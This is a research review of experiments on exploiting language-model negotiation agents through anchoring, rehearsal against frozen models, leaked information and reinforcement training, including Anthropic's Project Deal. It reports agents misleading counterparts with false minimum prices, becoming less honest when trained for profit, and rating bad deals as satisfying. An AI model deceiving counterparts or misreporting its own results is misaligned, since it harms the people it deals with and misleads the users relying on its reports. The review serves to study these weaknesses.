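# Empirical evidence on the exploitation of language-model negotiation and marketplace agents, 2023 to 2026

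## Bargaining terms and how to separate rehearsal from general weakness

A language-model negotiation agent is a program that haggles for a person or a firm. A large language model reads the other side's messages and writes the replies, following private instructions on what to buy or sell and its price limit. Most tests use simulated sales, though a few now involve real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees without human approval of any deal.

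Language-model agents can lose money in a negotiation in several ways. An extreme opening price, or anchor, can move the final price towards it. False claims about costs or rival buyers can draw concessions. In a prompt injection, the other side inserts text that the agent follows as if its own user had written it. Human negotiators also fall for anchors and false claims, but an opponent can't practise on a copy of them. A firm that expects to face an agent running on a public model can run as many trial negotiations against that model as it is willing to pay for, then keep the tactics that worked. The agents' losses may come from this rehearsal, or they may lose nearly as much to an opponent that has never encountered their model. Separating these explanations requires a few terms from bargaining theory and some subtraction.

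### How an agent is built, and why an opponent can rehearse

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, used a very simple setup with two separate instances of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, one as seller and one as buyer. They gave each a prompt with its role, aim and private limit. The seller's prompt set a minimum acceptable price and forbade any deal below it. On each turn, the model wrote a strategy in parentheses and then a move: an offer, a counteroffer, an acceptance, a rejection or an end to the conversation. The software deleted the strategy and passed on only the move. The price limit was only an instruction in the prompt, and in early runs the agents sometimes treated it as a target and compromised on it, so the researchers had to keep repeating that it was absolute.

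Other experiments add to the same basic design. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) had the models fill in tagged fields and hid some of them, such as the reasoning, from the other side. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) replaced prose offers with formal commands, so a price mentioned in conversation is not binding until the agent also submits it as an offer. Its prompts also gave bargaining advice, such as to open aggressively and pace concessions. In Project Deal, the private information came from an interview of under ten minutes, in which Claude asked each employee what to sell, what to buy and at what prices.

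An opponent can usually get access to the model behind an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents and found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. An opponent can therefore rehearse in the plainest way, by writing a plausible private instruction, giving it to the same model and bargaining with the result. Studying recorded games also counts as rehearsal. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) forecasts an agent's bargaining decisions from a small number of observed interactions, and warns that the same technique could extract an agent's concession patterns to exploit them.

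A rehearsal copy never matches the real agent exactly, because a language model normally picks its words with some randomness and the opponent does not have the user's real price limit. Rehearsal therefore reveals only tendencies, which matter if they are strong enough to be worth money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies the idealized case, in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do in the actual game.

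Some weaknesses are generic, meaning that many models share them and any opponent can exploit them, whichever of those models it faces. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) found one in six current models, among them Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, when they played a guessing game called matching pennies. The row player picks Top or Bottom and wants to match; the column player picks Left or Right and wants to mismatch. In equilibrium the row player should choose Top half the time, however large its own prize for a match there. When Foster raised that prize to eight times the base amount, all six models, with reasoning switched on, chose Top in 95 percent or more of their replies. A column player who always picks Right, which mismatches Top, then earns at least 1.95 times the base prize on average, compared with 1.5 times in equilibrium.

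The same experiments also found biases that nobody would guess from general knowledge of language models. With reasoning switched off, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its label was the letter Z than when it was W. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 points less often under the label J than under F. To learn of such biases, an opponent has to play the particular model or read about someone who did. Foster points out that users who delegate to the same model may share its biases, so experience against one agent could help against other instances. The game was matching pennies, and a bias towards the letter Z would be no use in a sale, but the distinction between weaknesses found through rehearsal and those predictable from general knowledge also applies to bargaining.

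### Reservation price, agreement zone and surplus

Suppose a seller can produce a chair for 60 and a buyer values it at 100. The seller does better to walk away than to sell below 60, and the buyer does better to walk away than to pay more than 100, so these are their reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal, and this range is the agreement zone. If they settle on 72, the seller's surplus, or gain over walking away, is 12, and the buyer's is 28.

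The two surpluses add up to 40 at any price in the zone. Here the seller took 30 percent of the total and the buyer 70 percent. An even split would have put the price at 80. That price is also the Nash bargaining solution, the standard theoretical reference point when both sides know both limits. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) compares its agents' prices with this solution.

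Surplus can be negative. A seller who values a chair at 60 and accepts 55 loses 5. If the buyer values the chair at only 50, there is no agreement zone, and the right outcome is no deal and a surplus of zero for both. About 35 percent of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generated had no agreement zone. They included these scenarios to catch agents that close a deal when they should leave.

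Failed negotiations have to be included in an opponent's average gain, as zeros. An opponent that takes 30 of the 40 units at stake in each deal but drives away half its counterparts averages 15, while one that always splits evenly averages 20. If only completed deals were counted, the first would look better, at 30 against 20. The opponent's gain and the target's loss are also separate measurements, because both sides lose when talks fail, even though each unit one side gains in a completed sale comes from the other.

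An opponent's gain is an even less reliable sign of the target's loss when they bargain over several issues. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large competition between negotiation prompts. It included distributive bargaining, in which the two sides settle only a price, as in the sale of a chair. It also included integrative bargaining, in which they settle several terms at once, as a landlord and a tenant or a recruiter and a job candidate do. Suppose a longer lease is worth 300 to the landlord and costs the tenant 100 in lost flexibility. If the tenant accepts it in return for 200 off the rent, each gains 100. Trading concessions across issues is called log-rolling, and it lets an opponent raise its own score while the target's also rises. A high score in integrative bargaining is therefore no evidence of exploitation unless the target's score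 is also reported.

### Splitting the gain

Call the agent whose losses are at issue the target, T, and let s(a,T) be the average surplus that an opponent a earns against it. T is a frozen model, meaning that its weights and instructions stay fixed while the opponent learns. The arithmetic needs three versions of the opponent:

- a0 has had no preparation.
- aT is a prepared opponent: its makers have tuned its prompt, rules or weights in trial games against T.
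- aU has had the same amount of tuning against a different model, U, and has never met T.

Tuning on T raised the opponent's surplus by s(aT,T) − s(a0,T). Adding and subtracting s(aU,T) divides that gain in two:

s(aT,T) − s(a0,T) = ( s(aU,T) − s(a0,T) ) + ( s(aT,T) − s(aU,T) )

The first bracket is the part that transfers, which an opponent can have without practising on T. The second is the target-specific gain, which depends on having practised on T rather than U.

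In an invented example, again using the chair, T is the seller with a cost of 60, the opponent is the buyer with a value of 100, and every negotiation ends in a deal. The buyer pays T an average of 78 without preparation, 73 after tuning on U, and 70 after tuning on T, so its average surplus is 22, 27 and 30 respectively. The total gain from tuning on T is 8, of which 5 transfers from tuning on U and 3 is specific to T. If T's user could hide which model was selling, and the opponent had to fall back on what it learned from U, the user would save 3 per chair but still lose the other 5.

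The makers of aU still rehearsed to earn the 5, and they may have needed thousands of trial games to find the trick behind it. The split shows only that those games did not have to be against T.

The 5 also doesn't capture everything that generic weakness costs. The unprepared buyer already took 22 out of 40, and some of that may be due to softness in T that any buyer could exploit without first discovering it. This softness shows up only in a0's own score, and real models do have it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had copies of the same model bargain with each other. In one condition the seller knew both reservation prices, while the buyer knew only its own and a range for the seller's. For all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the uninformed buyer took 58 to 70 percent of the surplus, although theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of it. The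 informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. Comparing the buyer's scores before and after tuning would completely miss gains like these, which required no practice, because they are already included in s(a0,T).

Earlier research on poker produced all three quantities. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) took seven poker programs as targets, typically observed each for five million hands, built a statistical model of its play and computed a best response to that model. They then played each tuned strategy against its own target and the other six. They also entered an approximate equilibrium strategy, which was not tuned to any opponent and can stand in for a0. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and the last three columns apply the split to them.

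| Target T | Other program U | a0 | aU | aT | Total gain | Transfers | Target-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1239 | S1399 | 70 | 75 | 106 | 36 | 5 | 31 |
| S1239 | PsOpti6 | 70 | −36 | 106 | 36 | −106 | 142 |
| PsOpti4 | PsOpti6 | 36 | −79 | 137 | 101 | −115 | 216 |

S1239 and S1399 are nearly identical, differing only in how long their makers ran the same computation. A strategy tuned on S1399 won 75 from S1239, while one tuned on S1239 itself won 106. The untuned program won 70 (a0), so tuning on S1239 added 36 and tuning on S1399 added only 5, about 14 percent as much. Leaving out a0 would give a transfer rate of about 70 percent (75/106) and wrongly suggest that most of the gain from tuning carried over.

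The choice of U matters just as much. When U is PsOpti6, the strategy tuned elsewhere loses to S1239, so the transferable part becomes negative and the target-specific part rises to 142, even though S1239 is the same in both rows. A target-specific figure is always relative to some other model, so a test with several of these models is more informative than a test with one.

Learned policies in other games can be brittle in the same way. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that agents learning alongside each other can overfit to their partners' behaviour, and proposed a measure of the effect. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game for language models, the model Luna lost its first four training games against one bot, won the next twenty, and then won only 23 of 80 against a panel of eight language models.

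*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) proves for two negotiation games that no single strategy is the best reply to every possible opponent, so knowing the opponent can in principle help in bargaining too. The proof does not give the size of that gain, which could be small because chatbots from rival companies may resemble each other far more than two poker programs do. Foster's six models, for example, erred in the same direction.

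Experiments on language models supply some of the quantities. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) measured the total gain by playing an opponent against a fixed target before and after tuning the opponent. Competitions and other training experiments, such as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), supply others. Where aU is missing, the usual substitute is a transfer test, which plays aT against models absent from its preparation. This test is easier to run but harder to interpret. If aT earns less from U than from T, its tactics may not have transferred, or U may just be the tougher bargainer. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an unprepared opponent's score against U.

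### Two confounds

The subtraction works only if the three opponents differ only in their practice, but they often run on different models too. If a0 runs on a small model and aT on a large one, part of the measured gain is ordinary skill, and that part can be substantial. In Project Deal, the same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Claude Opus 4.5 sold it in one run than when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold it in another, in a market where the median price was $12. Neither agent had rehearsed. Vaccaro and colleagues avoided the problem by running every entrant's prompt on GPT-4o-mini with a standard set of instructions, so that no entrant could win by bringing a better model.

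The other confound, which is harder to see, is that an opponent practising against T in a particular scenario learns about both T and the scenario, and its score doesn't separate the two. In the rice sale in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' dataset, the seller's reservation price for a kilogram is always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's is always between $2.10 and $3.00. A buyer that has played this often enough can work out that it never needs to pay more than $2.10, whatever model is selling. If aU practised on the same rice sale, this knowledge is counted in the transferable part and mistaken for a general weakness of language models. If aU practised on something else, it is counted in the target-specific part and mistaken for knowledge of T.

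The remedy is to score the opponents on a scenario that none of them has seen. In Vaccaro and colleagues' preliminary round, entrants refined their prompts on the sale of a used lamp, and the organisers then tested the prompts on the sale of a used table, which they had not disclosed. The two cases are similar, since both are single-price sales of second-hand furniture, so an opponent could still carry over tactics that suit only that kind of deal.

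## Controlled experiments with scripted tactics: opening prices, concessions and false claims

The least prepared opponents in these experiments have a tactic but no practice. Researchers add a line to the opponent's prompt, telling it to open high or sound desperate, for example, or give it private information, and then score the first games it plays. This opponent is a0 from the previous section with that one addition, so nothing it wins depends on practice.

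Bianchi and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on NegotiationArena, the platform they built for *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*. They instructed one agent to act cunning or feign desperation when negotiating with an ordinary GPT-4 agent. Feigning desperation raised the instructed agent's payoff by about 20 percent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues later pointed out that the study measured only payoffs and didn't vary what information each agent had. The study therefore can't show whether the target believed the act or would have conceded to any pressure. Later experiments changed one factor at a time, starting with the opening price.

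### Opening prices

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, took 161 items from a set of Craigslist listings, each with a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer. Two agents haggled over each item twice, for up to 20 turns. In the baseline, the seller had no special instruction. In the second condition, the seller's prompt included an instruction to start above its target price but didn't specify a figure. The third condition kept that instruction and added a warning to the buyer's prompt that the seller would do this.

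The table gives the average final price on a scale converted from the study's utility scores, where 0 is the buyer's target price and 100 is the seller's. Two of the buyers, o1 and QwQ, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they reply. The seller was GPT-4o for o1 and Qwen2.5 for QwQ, and every other buyer faced a copy of itself.

| Buyer | No tactic | High opening | High opening, buyer warned |
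|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 99 | 94 |
| o1 | 55 | 83 | 69 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3 | 41 | 85 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 70 | 97 | 84 |
| QwQ | 50 | 67 | 49 |

Adding one sentence to the seller's prompt moved the price by 17 to 44 points. Against GPT-4o, the seller got nearly its full target price because it started above the target and came down to it. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. The ordinary seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. The anchoring seller opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450, which was $300 more.

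Reasoning gave less protection than the paper's summary suggests. Without a warning, o1 lost 28 points to the tactic and GPT-4o lost 26, although QwQ resisted better than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from. A warning helped the reasoning models most. It halved o1's loss and eliminated QwQ's. Takenami and colleagues also compared 50 cases in which warned o1 and GPT-4o buyers faced the same opening price, and o1 got the lower final price in 35. In the apartment sale, after an opening price of $2,850, GPT-4o paid $2,400 and o1 paid $1,950. But much of that difference is ordinary bargaining skill. Warned o1 buyers paid 25 points less on average than warned GPT-4o buyers, but they already paid 18 points less when the seller used no tactic.

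The agents judged their own negotiations poorly. After each sale they filled in a satisfaction questionnaire designed for human negotiators. In 32 of the 50 cases that the researchers read closely, the GPT-4o buyer was more satisfied after the anchored sale than after the ordinary one, although it had paid more. It seems to have counted the discount from an inflated price as a success. A user who asks such an agent how the negotiation went may be told that it went well even when the deal was bad.

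In a smaller experiment, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025) set the opening price themselves. Their paper, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, introduces BargainArena, a benchmark with six kinds of market. In the simplest, a seller offered a camera at an opening price of either $550 or $520. The lower opening price saved Gemini 1.5 Pro $12.50 on average, Gemini 1.0 Pro $14.80 and Gemini 1.5 Flash $5.40, or 18 to 49 percent of the $30 difference. In a third version the buyer named the first price, which helped only the models that could open well: the two Pro models paid less still, $423 and $435, but Flash paid $486, more than in either of the other versions.

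The successor to BargainArena, called AgoraBench, has nine markets and a buyer's score called MERIT. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, fitted the score to people's judgements of which buyer had bargained better. It combines the buyer's share of the surplus, the match between what it wanted and what it bought, and its "negotiation power", which is

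(opening price − final price) / (opening price − seller's cost).

This last component gives buyers a higher score when the seller's opening price was inflated. Suppose the camera costs the seller $400 and the buyer pays $450. The buyer scores 0.67 if the seller opened at $550, but only 0.58 if the seller opened at $520. The component received a substantial positive weight, so the human judges apparently also gave credit for discounts from inflated prices.

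All of these buyers run on models from 2023 to early 2025. The evidence on newer models is mainly correlational. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The two sides bargained over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

When the buyer made the first offer, opening and final terms had a correlation of 0.911 for quantity and 0.862 for payment. Much of this reflects demand, because buyers with high demand ask for large quantities and get them, while buyers with low demand ask for small ones. Within each group, the quantity correlation is only 0.349 or 0.310, while the payment correlation is higher, at 0.687 and 0.628. When the seller opened, pooling the groups lowered the payment correlation instead. Sellers couldn't tell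 the two kinds of buyer apart and proposed about 60 units to both, so the pooled correlation was 0.381, compared with 0.725 and 0.478 within the groups. Opening and final payments are therefore related, but the correlation doesn't show that the opening caused the final figure, since a stubborn agent both opens high and concedes little.

Liang and Xu found a similar pattern in matches between rival companies' best models. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers claimed 82 to 92 percent of the surplus. When it played a copy of itself, the two sides split the surplus almost evenly. Against GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, it took 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to quote its cost plus a small margin, and it kept only 27 percent. None of these agents had practised against the others.

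Automated search against a fixed model has since found anchoring again. Shopping agents in simulated marketplaces tend to favour the first proposal they receive.

### Concessions that buy nothing

A negotiator who knows what the other side cares about should find it easier to log-roll, or trade concessions across issues. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for language models. Their agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value and warranty. Each side valued the terms according to private weights, drawn at random for each negotiation. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

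In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice to use the critical ones as leverage and never concede them without getting something in return. Each condition had 100 negotiations. On the study's scale, a score of 0 means the outcome is worth the same to the agent as walking away, and 1 is the agent's ideal contract.

When only the seller had the list, its average score in completed deals fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the uninformed buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of talks that failed also rose, from 13 to 22 percent. If failed talks count as zero, the buyer's gain disappears (0.566 before, 0.561 after) and the seller's loss grows (from 0.388 to 0.314). With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's gain was the same size and failures did not increase, so the uninformed buyer benefited even when failures are counted. Giving the list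 only to the buyer changed the buyer's score little, raising it by 0.016 with Qwen and lowering it by 0.013 with DeepSeek.

The agents had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract, from each agent's written reasoning, what it believed the other side wanted. By the middle of the negotiation more than 70 percent of informed buyers' beliefs were right about both the term and the direction. The failure came later, when the agents turned these beliefs into offers. To locate it, the researchers computed two numbers for each revised offer. The first is the concession:

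c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

The sum covers the terms the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. For each term, d is +1 if the agent believed the other side wanted more of it and −1 if less, and Δ is the change in the agent's own offer. The second number, g, is how far the same offer moved in the agent's favour, averaged over the terms the agent valued most.

A seller who adds a warranty the buyer wants and raises the price at the same time is making a trade, with both c and g positive. If the seller adds the warranty and changes nothing else, c is positive but g is zero, so the warranty is a gift. On turns with a concession, g was usually near zero or negative. With Qwen, the informed side got the least in return for its concessions, and knowing what the buyer wanted mainly helped the seller choose what to give away.

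In the final contracts, when the two sides had wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or the interior did not make up the loss through a higher price. Their prices differed by less than $1,000 on average from those in deals where the buyer gave way.

This also helps explain why the opening price mattered so much, because agents that don't trade one term against another have little reason to move the price far from where it started. In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. The software probably strengthened the effect. An agent's offer listed only the terms it wanted to change, and the program filled in the rest from the current offer, so a price that nobody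 contested would have stayed the same. The prompts also urged both sides to converge on a deal.

Making the agents plan their trades didn't help. In a further test, each agent had to fill in a template before every offer, naming one thing to give and one to demand. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, while the seller planned to include the accessories and demand that the trade-in go back to $5,000. Both proposals were reasonable, but they didn't bring the two sides closer to a deal. Among informed Qwen agents, failed talks rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the contracts were no closer to efficient.

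Smaller models can make even simpler mistakes. An opponent could have beaten one GPT-4o-mini buyer just by waiting. Oh and colleagues report that it offered $480, cut its offer to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480 and closed the deal.

### False claims and private information

Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied whether each side knew the other's reservation price. In their game, both agents name a price and send a message in each of six rounds. A deal closes at the midpoint of the two prices as soon as the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask. In the four conditions, both sides know the other's reservation price, only the seller does, only the buyer does, or neither does. An agent that doesn't know the other's reservation price gets the range it comes from. Each of five models played itself 80 times in every condition, bargaining over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap.

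Agents that knew more than their counterparts regularly misled them. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could accept as little as $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price", 51 percent more. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. The study rated honesty rather than counting lies. GPT-5.2, which was shown both sides' true limits, scored each informed agent from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). Scores averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the level for statements that are misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents scored 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order but found more outright lies.

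Informed agents made misleading claims that uninformed agents partly believed, yet the informed agents got less of the surplus. As the previous section reported, the informed seller got the smaller share with every model. When only the buyer knew both limits, the uninformed seller took 62 to 68 percent of the surplus. When both sides had full information, the split was close to even.

Opening prices explain most of this. A buyer who knows only the range of the seller's possible limits tends to bid near the bottom of that range, which is usually below the seller's actual limit. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in 66 to 71 percent of negotiations, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both sides had full information. These offers unintentionally acted as anchors, and the informed agent, who could see that a profitable deal existed, accepted less favorable terms to get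 it.

To measure how much the messages contributed, the researchers removed them and let GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices. The uninformed buyer lost about half its advantage, while the uninformed seller's hardly changed. Prices therefore accounted for most of the advantage, and where messages mattered, they seem to have helped the side with less private information.

These results are limited because each model played only against itself, and the dataset makes an extreme opening safer than it would be in a real market. It always places the seller's limit in the lower half of a price band and the buyer's in the upper half. The effect was also absent in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

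Leaks do more harm against a rule-based opponent. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), language-model agents bargain for their users against a program that always gives the same reply to the same message. The researchers inserted one sentence in which the agent disclosed confidential information, then compared runs with and without it. Where the agent would otherwise have kept quiet and both runs ended in a deal, the disclosure reduced its normalised surplus by 0.30 to 0.32. The deal rate also fell by 11 to 18 percentage points. Even without the inserted sentence, agents disclosed something in up to 42 percent of runs. Leaking is thus a general weakness that a simple program exploits every time, although an untrained language model may fail to do so.

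Liang and Xu tested something close to a false claim about patience. Their prompts told both agents how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. These announcements accounted for 14 percent of all variation in how rational deals split the surplus, while the models' capability tier accounted for about 1 percent. The researchers then examined cases where the announced figure differed from the true one. For a seller who actually kept 70 percent of the value after each round, announcing that it kept 90 percent gave the best average result with seven of the nine models. The buyer had no way to check the figure, but the announcement changed the seller's own behaviour as well as the buyer's expectations, so this isn't a clean test of deception.

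### Training one side against a fixed opponent

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained agents to bargain for profit. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B against another copy that stayed frozen. In each training step, the learner attempted each of 64 scenarios 16 times, and the training reinforced the replies that had earned the most. Failed talks counted as zero. The researchers tried two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each update.

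A trained buyer that knew both limits pushed the price down by about 45 percent of the surplus compared with its untrained version. A trained seller pushed it up by 35 percent with GRPO and 47 percent with CISPO. In deals with the CISPO seller, the average price was slightly above the frozen buyer's reservation price. The buyer's average share of the surplus fell from 63 percent to minus 3 percent, so it would have done better never to deal. The seller's aggression also lowered its deal rate by 28 percentage points.

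Both agents became less honest with training, although honesty was not part of the reward. The buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35 points on the four-point scale, and the seller's by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the method. Untrained agents had misled the other side and gained nothing by it, but the trained buyer's messages helped it get better prices. When the researchers removed the messages, its price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller kept its price advantage without messages but closed only 2.5 percent of negotiations, down from 63 percent.

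The trained agents never played against a different model, so how much of this was specific to the target is unknown. They kept their advantage when negotiating over more expensive goods, with prices up to $10,000. The CISPO seller raised the price by 35 to 58 percent of the surplus in all twelve combinations of price level and information. The advantage therefore did not come from memorising the price of rice, but it may have come from learning how every scenario splits its price band.

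Training one model as both buyer and seller at once also led to unfair outcomes. Prices favoured the seller in most conditions, and the agents reached fewer deals.

### Full disclosure and the last offer

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling both sides everything solves the problems that secrets may cause in negotiation. It used ten models, from GPT-5 mini to GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A seller with a cost and a buyer with a value took turns making offers. At the lowest level of disclosure, each agent knew only its own figure and the range from which both figures were drawn. At the middle level, the agents also learned whether a price profitable to both existed. At the highest level, they saw both figures. Each model played itself in 30 negotiations per condition, with a limit of two, four or six messages.

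With full disclosure, some models made more deals, but the deals were far more lopsided. Under a two-message limit, one side proposes and the other can only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the proposal took 69 percent of the surplus at the middle level of disclosure and 97 percent with full disclosure. When the buyer proposed, the seller's share fell from 27 percent to 0.4 percent. With six messages, most models divided the surplus more fairly, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 99 percent when they opened the negotiation and 17 percent when the buyer did.

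Erdogan and colleagues describe this as an advantage of moving first, but the rules suggest it may come from making the last offer. The final message can only accept or refuse, and every message limit is even, so the side that starts also makes the last possible offer, in the first message of two or the fifth of six. A responder who cares only about money should accept any last offer above zero, so standard theory predicts that the starter gets nearly everything, whatever the limit. GPT-5.1's behavior was consistent with this. With full disclosure, 57 percent of its six-message negotiations reached the fifth message, compared with 17 percent at the middle disclosure level. In about three quarters of those last offers, it raised its demand.

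To do this, an opponent needs to know the target's limit and control the final offer, but it needs no practice against the target. The harm comes from letting such an opponent stall until the final offer, and accepting at that point isn't a mistake. Having more messages helped models that used them to resist. On a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 leaves one side with nothing, Claude Opus 5.5's agreements with full disclosure rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six, and GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.06 to 0.83.

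In a companion game, agents swapped quantities of several goods. Some again made false claims, which their targets sometimes caught. In one negotiation, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share from 27 to 93 percent. The other agent objected and got a better deal. In another, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed, but Gemini disputed this and secured the best trade available.

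### Whether stronger models lose less

Stronger models are much better at refusing deals that lose money. Liang and Xu grouped their nine models into three tiers and told every agent to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. Both sides ran on the same model, and no tactic was involved. In the lowest tier, 19.2 percent of negotiations still ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6 percent in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Two older models without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all the bad contracts. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

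In the bargaining game of Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5, a recent model, still tried to accept a loss-making offer in 8.9 percent of negotiations when it knew only its own limit, but never did so when it knew both sides' limits. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* found no significant link within the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families between a model's size and how well it kept its duties to its user.

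More capable models are also more effective opponents. The informed agents in the car and rice sales failed to use what they knew to their advantage, but some of the strongest models in the goods-swapping game managed to. When GPT-6 Sol agents could see each other's exact values instead of only a ranking, they made more counteroffers that reduced the other side's gain by more than they raised their own. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to do this, such counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percent of the total available, and the first agent's fell by 22.5 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 shifted in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 used the same information to find trades that left both sides better off.

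## Unprepared models of unequal strength, in simulation and with real goods

The simplest way to measure how much an opponent can win without preparation is to change the model on one side and keep everything else the same. Neither agent has been tuned or has practised against the other. If the stronger model still does much better, a user can lose money to an opponent that has done nothing except pay for it.

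### Project Deal

Anthropic ran this experiment with its own employees' belongings. Each of the 69 volunteers in its San Francisco office got a $100 budget and an agent whose instructions came from the interview described earlier. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack, the company's chat software.

Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, exchanging the goods in person for 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between models therefore rests on simulated deals, although the goods and the owners' wishes were real.

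Each participant's goods and instructions were the same in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Across 782 deals, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a fifth of the median price ($12) and about an eighth of the mean ($20.05). Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Their items were 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

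In one case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken folding bike in two markets. It sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The sales of a lab-grown ruby followed the pattern of the anchoring experiments. Opus asked $60 and several bidders pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap probably overstates what a Haiku buyer loses, because the two averages cover different items. With the item held constant, Haiku buyers paid $2.45 more than Opus buyers, as noted above. Even that difference may not come entirely from haggling, because the agents chose whom to deal with, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

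The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Participants saw the results of all four markets and rated them before they learned which one counted. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. A real customer would see only one outcome, and so would have even less chance of spotting the difference.

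Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard, while others had asked for a friendly manner because they were dealing with colleagues. To see whether this mattered, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark the aggressive ones. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Controlling for asking price reduced the difference to about $1, which was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which was also not a significant difference.

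Controlling for asking prices is reasonable, since people who ask for more may simply own better things. But the control may also remove part of the effect being measured, because asking a high price is itself an aggressive tactic, and it was the only one in the experiments of Takenami and colleagues. Anthropic also assigned the models at random, while participants picked their own instructions, so the evidence that the model mattered is much stronger than the evidence that instructions didn't.

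Nobody in this market was trying to exploit anyone. The participants were colleagues at an AI company who had volunteered and were spending $100 their employer had given them. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. So the experiment measured the advantage a stronger model gains in ordinary, friendly trading.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), handled the instructions more carefully. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes. Their agents then pitched and bargained with one another to trade these books for ones their owners would enjoy.

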